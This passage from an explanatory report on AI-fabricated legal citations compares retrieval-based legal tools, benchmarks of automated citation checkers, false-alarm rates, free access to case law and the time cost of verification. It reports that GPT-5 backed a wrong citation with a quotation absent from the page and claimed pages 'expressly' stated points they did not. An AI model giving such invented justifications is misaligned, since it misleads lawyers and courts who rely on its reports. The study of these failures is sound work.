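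The results by type of question are better evidence that the database itself helped. Lexis+ AI gave 29 accurate answers on local, disputed and recent law, compared with 12 from GPT-4, but the two did equally well on well-known law. A greater willingness to decline can't explain this pattern. A better underlying model might explain part of it, but then Lexis+ AI should also have done better on well-known law, unless GPT-4 was already close to the best possible score there. Most likely, retrieval supplied law that GPT-4 didn't know.

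A direct test would ask one model the same questions without documents, with the passages a search system finds, and with passages a lawyer has chosen as the right ones. Comparing the first two results would show how much retrieval helps in practice. Comparing the last two would show how many errors come from poor search. Any errors that remained with the lawyer's passages would come from the model's reading or writing. Graders would also need to count invented cases separately from misgrounded ones and record the number of citations in each answer, so that others could calculate error rates per answer or per citation.

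*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, a newer paper, argues that existing tests of legal retrieval don't analyze search and writing separately. It introduces ClaimRAG-LAW, a dataset in French and English that includes the kind of questions people without legal training ask. Scoring individual claims would also remove the penalty that Westlaw's tool received for writing long answers, since one false sentence among twenty would count as one error in twenty.

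LLRX's February 2026 review, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, still relies on error rates of 17, 33 and 43 percent from spring 2024. Those figures predate LexisNexis's Protégé and the agent version of CoCounsel. These newer products could be much better than their predecessors, but they were not part of the 2024 test.

Lawyers today are also less likely to be choosing between retrieval and no retrieval, because general chatbots search too. The choice increasingly depends on which documents a tool searches and how well it reads them. The 6-point lead for sources in the Vals AI test is modest evidence in favor of searching legal databases. It comes from three smaller companies' tools in July 2025, and the owners of the two largest databases did not take part.

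## Checking citations after the draft is written

The tools in these tests search for opinions before they write. A program can also search afterward to check the citations in a finished draft. The check is the same whether a chatbot, a legal research product or a person wrote the draft, because the program only compares the citations with the courts' published opinions.

### From lookup to judgment

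A full check has seven steps.

| Step | What the checker needs | Judgment required |
|---|---|---|
| Extract each citation from the draft | A list of reporter abbreviations | Almost none |
| Look it up | A database of citations | None, unless several cases match |
| Compare the case name | The database record | A little, because of abbreviations |
| Open the cited page | A copy with official page numbers | None |
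| Compare the quotation | The full text of the opinion | A little, if some words differ |
| Judge whether the case supports the sentence | Often the whole opinion | A lot |
| Check later history | A citator | Some, if a court overruled only part of the decision |

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains how CourtListener handles the first two steps. Its software finds everything in a text that looks like a case citation and searches for it in the database. "33 Umbrella 422" has the right form, but there is no reporter named Umbrella, so the software marks it as invalid. "1 U.S. 200" names a real reporter but matches no decision, so the result is "not found". "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and the software returns the two cases that fit. The user must compare the case names. The software also skips statutes, law journal articles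 and short references such as "id." (the source just cited), so it won't catch false citations of those kinds.

Software has trouble comparing case names, which people do easily. In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi tested CiteCheck AI, which compares them automatically. He uploaded the filing from *Mata*, and the program flagged every invented case within about 50 seconds. It also caught the fakes he had added to an old brief of his own. But it flagged a genuine case because his brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database had "United States Department of Justice". The program rated the names 71.7 percent similar, below the 80 percent required for a match. Ambrogi didn't mind, since he would rather recheck a good citation than miss a bad one.

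Checking a quotation is mostly a text search, but slight differences in wording require judgment. Liu and colleagues treated "fact checking" in place of "factchecking" as too minor to count either way, whereas the missing "typically" in *Fivehouse* changed the rule. According to Free Law Project's *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener*, the organization has nearly finished preparing the data for a free citator, which would help with checking a case's later history.

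All seven steps examine only what the draft cites, so they won't reveal that it leaves out a decision that controls the outcome. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research, and that a New York judge has called ignoring appellate authority a major problem with AI-generated filings.

### A benchmark with planted errors

Liu and colleagues tested how well models carry out every step except the last. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs written before chatbots and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case held that chatbots had written for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. They checked each statement against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right. The earlier study's test for contradictions had passed 115 of the 300, so at least 73 of those were wrong.

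The test used 390 of these 1,300 excerpts. A model had to list every faulty passage and was scored on recall, the share of the errors that it flagged, and precision, the share of its flags that were right.

GPT-5 acted as an agent that could look up citations, open and search opinions, and search the web. As it worked, it recorded each citation as correct, false or undecided. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, using Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener.

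| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |

For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20. Without any tools, GPT-5 found only 58. A lawyer checking one brief before filing would probably prefer GPT-5 with tools, but a court clerk screening hundreds of filings might not have time to review so many false alarms.

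The perfect score on nonexistent cases came from an easy test. To make sure that the planted citations were false, Liu and colleagues gave them reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, so checking them against a list of reporters is enough to expose them. Chatbots usually cite real reporters when they invent cases, as in the fabricated "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" in *LNU*.

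Wrong pincites (citations to a specific page) were the hardest errors to catch, which Liu and colleagues attribute to poor access. For many decisions, the official page numbers are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers.

One excerpt cited "130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the opinion starts on page 599. It found both phrases after looking up page 599, but that copy of the opinion didn't show the reporter's page numbers. At step 28 of the 30 it was allowed, GPT-5 searched the web and found a court committee's document that placed one of the phrases on page 608. It correctly left the citation unflagged.

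Checking a single page number can take a lot of work. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It used all 30 available steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, often repeating a search that had already failed. A whole brief would be much harder to check, since the longest one that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

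Missing page numbers can't explain all of GPT-5's misses, though, because they affected only about a fifth of the opinions and GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pincites.

### Judging whether the page supports the sentence

Verma removed the access problem by giving models the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion where a citation had no pincite. The models only had to decide whether the text supported the sentence. Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma altered the citations in three ways.

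| Change to the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models were good at catching citations to pages on the wrong topic, but bad at catching citations to pages that covered the right topic without supporting the claim. In the Trump casino example described earlier, GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and justified this with a quotation about judging a statement "within the context in which it was communicated", which isn't on the page. About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with a similar claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated the point. A lawyer who relied on the explanation instead of opening the page would have wrongly believed both that the citation was sound and that the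 page stated the point outright.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92 percent of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. A well-designed checker should therefore compare quotations with ordinary software and use the model only to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Verma's labels aren't perfect either. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample and agreed with the expected answer 84 to 88 percent of the time, so a few of the pages labeled wrong may support their sentences, and the true recall could be somewhat higher.

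Demir and Canbaz (2026) got much better results in *When Citations Mislead?*. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the parenthetical notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the deadline had passed)". The opinions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and don't address the rest. Seven models received the full opinion with each claim. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97 percent correctly, and most of the others scored between 90 and 95 percent. Gemini may have had an advantage, because it collected the sample claims and apparently wrote the test claims too.

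PARCEL is easier partly because half of its claims contradict the opinion. Across all seven models, 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4 percent of the claims that the opinion didn't address. The models had the most trouble with claims that mentioned a relevant precedent the opinion never cites. They classified 72 percent of those correctly on average, but Llama 3.3 classified only 24 percent correctly. The hardest contradicted claims attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority.

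Some of the errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the number of the traffic law, which does cover that offense. Demir and Canbaz count the verdict "supported" as wrong because the words aren't in the opinion. Most lawyers would accept the description, but a checker that fills gaps from memory will also accept claims when its memory is wrong.

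The PARCEL models detected contradictions more reliably than missing support, and missing support is also the problem with most of Verma's altered pages. Using several models may help, since there were only eight PARCEL claims that all seven models got wrong. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

### How many flags are right

A checker's usefulness also depends on how many bad citations there are to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are misgrounded. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8 percent of Verma's wrong pages. Its false positive rate, the share of good citations it wrongly flagged, was 13.1 percent. At those rates:

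- Bad citations caught: 50 × 0.598 ≈ 30
- Bad citations missed: 50 − 30 = 20
- Good citations flagged: 950 × 0.131 ≈ 124
- Share of flags that are right: 30 ÷ (30 + 124) ≈ 19 percent

About one in five of the citations the checker flags is actually bad. That share changes a great deal with the number of bad citations, even when the checker stays the same.

| Misgrounded, out of 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
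|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 130 | 4% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 124 | 19% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 105 | 53% |

These rates come from only one kind of planted error, wrong pages, while real drafts contain several kinds. Nobody knows the right starting figure for real filings either, so the calculation illustrates how such a checker behaves but can't predict how it would perform in practice.

Telling the model to be stricter doesn't solve the problem. Verma tried a prompt that required the model to look for the quoted words and reject a page that was merely on topic. GPT-5.4's recall rose to 73.2 percent, but its false positive rate rose to 19.5 percent. In the example with 50 bad citations, the stricter prompt would catch about seven more of them and raise 61 more false alarms.

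A checker like this is still useful as a second look. Among the 846 citations it doesn't flag, about 2.4 percent are bad, roughly half the original rate. But someone might read only the 154 flagged cases and file the rest unread. That person would save most of the reading but miss 20 bad citations and fall short of the duty to read every cited case.

### When a real case is missing from the database

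A database lookup can wrongly flag a real case as fabricated if the database lacks it. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. A careful checker should not have flagged any of them.

| Model | Genuine missing citations flagged as false |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

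Gemini mostly treated "not found" as proof that a citation was invented. GPT-5 usually kept looking, and confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources. For example, CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 searched the web and found a document from a 2014 federal case in Pennsylvania that cited the decision under the same number. It then found no match on Google Scholar either, but correctly concluded that an unpublished order might be missing there too.

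If an older court document cites a case, that is good evidence the case exists, since chatbots couldn't have invented it. Recent documents are much weaker evidence because briefs and even rulings now repeat invented cases. Claude Code had fewer false alarms because it searched for the opinion by its content. Finding the opinion this way shows that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right, so the check can miss a mismatched number.

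A citation that comes back "not found" may still be genuine. About 10 percent of the citations in the older briefs were missing from CourtListener. Suppose a chatbot drafts documents with 1,000 citations and fabricates 6.57 percent of them, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. If none of the 66 fabricated citations happens to match a real case's number, all of them will come back "not found", along with about 95 of the 934 genuine ones. Only about 41 percent of the missing citations would then be fabricated. A missing case therefore warrants a second search, by name and in another database, before anyone accuses a lawyer of inventing it.

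### Access to case law in the United States and Canada

That second search takes a minute for a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription, but other people may not be able to do it at all. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' official records system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per query.

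The Canadian legal profession's regulators maintain CanLII, a free legal database with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal wrote in 2025 that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The province's Human Rights Tribunal requires parties who use AI to verify its output in a trusted source such as CanLII, according to HRLSC's *Applicants Must Verify AI-Generated Information Before Legal Use or Risk Serious Consequences*, and all of the Tribunal's own decisions are on CanLII.

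Canada has largely avoided the pincite problem too, because its courts number the paragraphs of their judgments. A lawyer can cite paragraph 33, and a reader can find it in any copy. American pincites depend on a commercial publisher's page breaks.

But people may not read the cases even when access is free. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc*, Justice Myers (2026) found that every citation he examined in a lawyer's brief led to the right case on CanLII, but seven passages the lawyer presented as quotations from those cases were made up. Comparing only the case names would not have caught the false quotations. One clue was that the citations lacked the paragraph numbers that usually accompany a quotation.

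The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not understand how misreading a case could produce seven invented passages. He made no finding that AI was involved, but thought the invented passages might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". He suggested hypothetically that someone might have confirmed that each case was real and never looked for the quotations. He referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario.

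Princeton CITP points out that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so an open-source checker can't use it. CourtListener encourages them, and *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) explains that CourtListener's free connector for AI agents can verify citations as well as search. Canadians must therefore search CanLII's nearly complete records by hand, while Americans can check citations automatically for free, but against incomplete records.

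Self-represented litigants in the United States have the most trouble checking citations. They can often confirm for free that a case exists, but if a search fails, they may have no way to tell an invented case from an unpublished one. They also can't easily learn whether a later court overruled a case they do find. The safest course is to leave out any case whose opinion they can't open and read, even though this may exclude a real case that would have helped them.

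Many people who use AI for legal problems probably don't check what it tells them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI this way. A minority described checking the advice, for example by comparing several chatbots or asking other Reddit users. Most didn't mention checking, though some of them may have checked and not thought it worth mentioning.

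Courts hold people without lawyers to much the same standard as lawyers. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule requiring anyone who uses AI to "independently ensure" that a filing contains no fabricated cases. Williams, who works at one of the state's appellate courts, notes that the rule applies to people without lawyers, and found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

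Liu and colleagues worry that if sanctions rise while access to case law stays the same, people without lawyers may give up on AI, or find that hiring a lawyer is cheaper and less risky. They propose free access to all case law, court instructions that explain invented citations and how to check for them, and automated screening of documents at or before filing. New Jersey's December 2024 guide for self-represented litigants doesn't mention AI, and updating it would be cheap. Screening needs more caution because, at present, a court could question an honest filing that cites a real case missing from a free database.

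### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Even lawyers with access to every database must take time to check citations. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that this checking often leaves AI with negligible net value. Because lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to the court and AI's output is not reliably tied to reality, each gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand. In The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*, Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients.

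Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) is a reply from a practitioner. It makes several objections:

- Lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking is simply their job.
- Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long checking takes.
- General chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, and he pays too little attention to specialized ones.
- People make mistakes too, and many litigators cite cases they have never read.

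A British lawyer replied in the comments that it can take a long time to be sure a case doesn't exist, because there is nothing to find. Lawyers who take their citations from textbooks and citators don't have to make such searches.

Slaw is right that only the extra checking should count against AI. A lawyer who researches by hand normally reads a case before deciding to cite it, so much of the checking happens along the way. If a chatbot chooses the cases, the reading comes afterward. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, the reading takes five hours either way. AI adds about 40 minutes of looking up cases, plus the time to replace any that turn out to be false. It saves time overall if finding the cases and writing the draft by hand would have taken longer than that. A good research tool can probably save time on most briefs. A closed-book chatbot may not, because the lawyer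 has to research the point from scratch for each invented case.

Lawyers who used to cite cases without reading them will find AI slow if they check its citations carefully, because their old method was fast only because they skipped the reading.

Some evidence suggests that checking an AI's work doesn't always cancel the gains from using it. In a randomized trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made people both faster and more accurate at reviewing debt collection cases in which the court could rule for the creditor by default. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant passages in a legal complaint cut the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Pointing people to the relevant parts of a source seems to save more time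 than giving them a substitute for it. In both studies, however, people worked from documents they already had, so they didn't have to find out whether a case existed.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to work out when checking is worth the time. In a simple model, checking pays as long as the error rate is above

κ ÷ (c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error, c is the time lost if the error gets through, and R is the time it takes to fix an error the checker finds. Suppose an invented citation that gets through takes up 40 hours of a lawyer's time in explanations and hearings, while finding it takes 2 minutes and fixing it takes 10. The threshold is then 2 ÷ (2,400 − 10), or about 0.08 percent. GPT-5.1's fabrication rate was almost 80 times as high. If finding a misgrounded citation takes 15 minutes, the threshold is about 0.6 percent. Both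 figures for the lawyer's lost time are guesses, but checking would still be worthwhile even if they changed a lot.

Yuvaraj also seems to be wrong under this model, because the worthwhile amount of checking falls as AI becomes more accurate. It falls slowly, with a tenfold drop in the error rate saving about 2.3 × κ minutes. Checking grows only if people use AI to produce more text or if mistakes have more serious consequences. His paradox therefore describes a 2023 chatbot better than a tool that rarely errs.

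Trusting a tool too much leads to less checking. Lijo gave an AI reviewer a set of business briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures to check. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When told the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment didn't involve people, but a lawyer who has read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may behave similarly.

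Knowing the true error rate is therefore valuable, but lawyers mostly don't know it. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams objects that the necessary evidence doesn't exist, because studies cover particular products at a single moment and use methods that can't be compared. A firm could test a tool itself. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, it would have to check about 300 citations in a row, on the same kind of work, without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are bad. It might have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the product.
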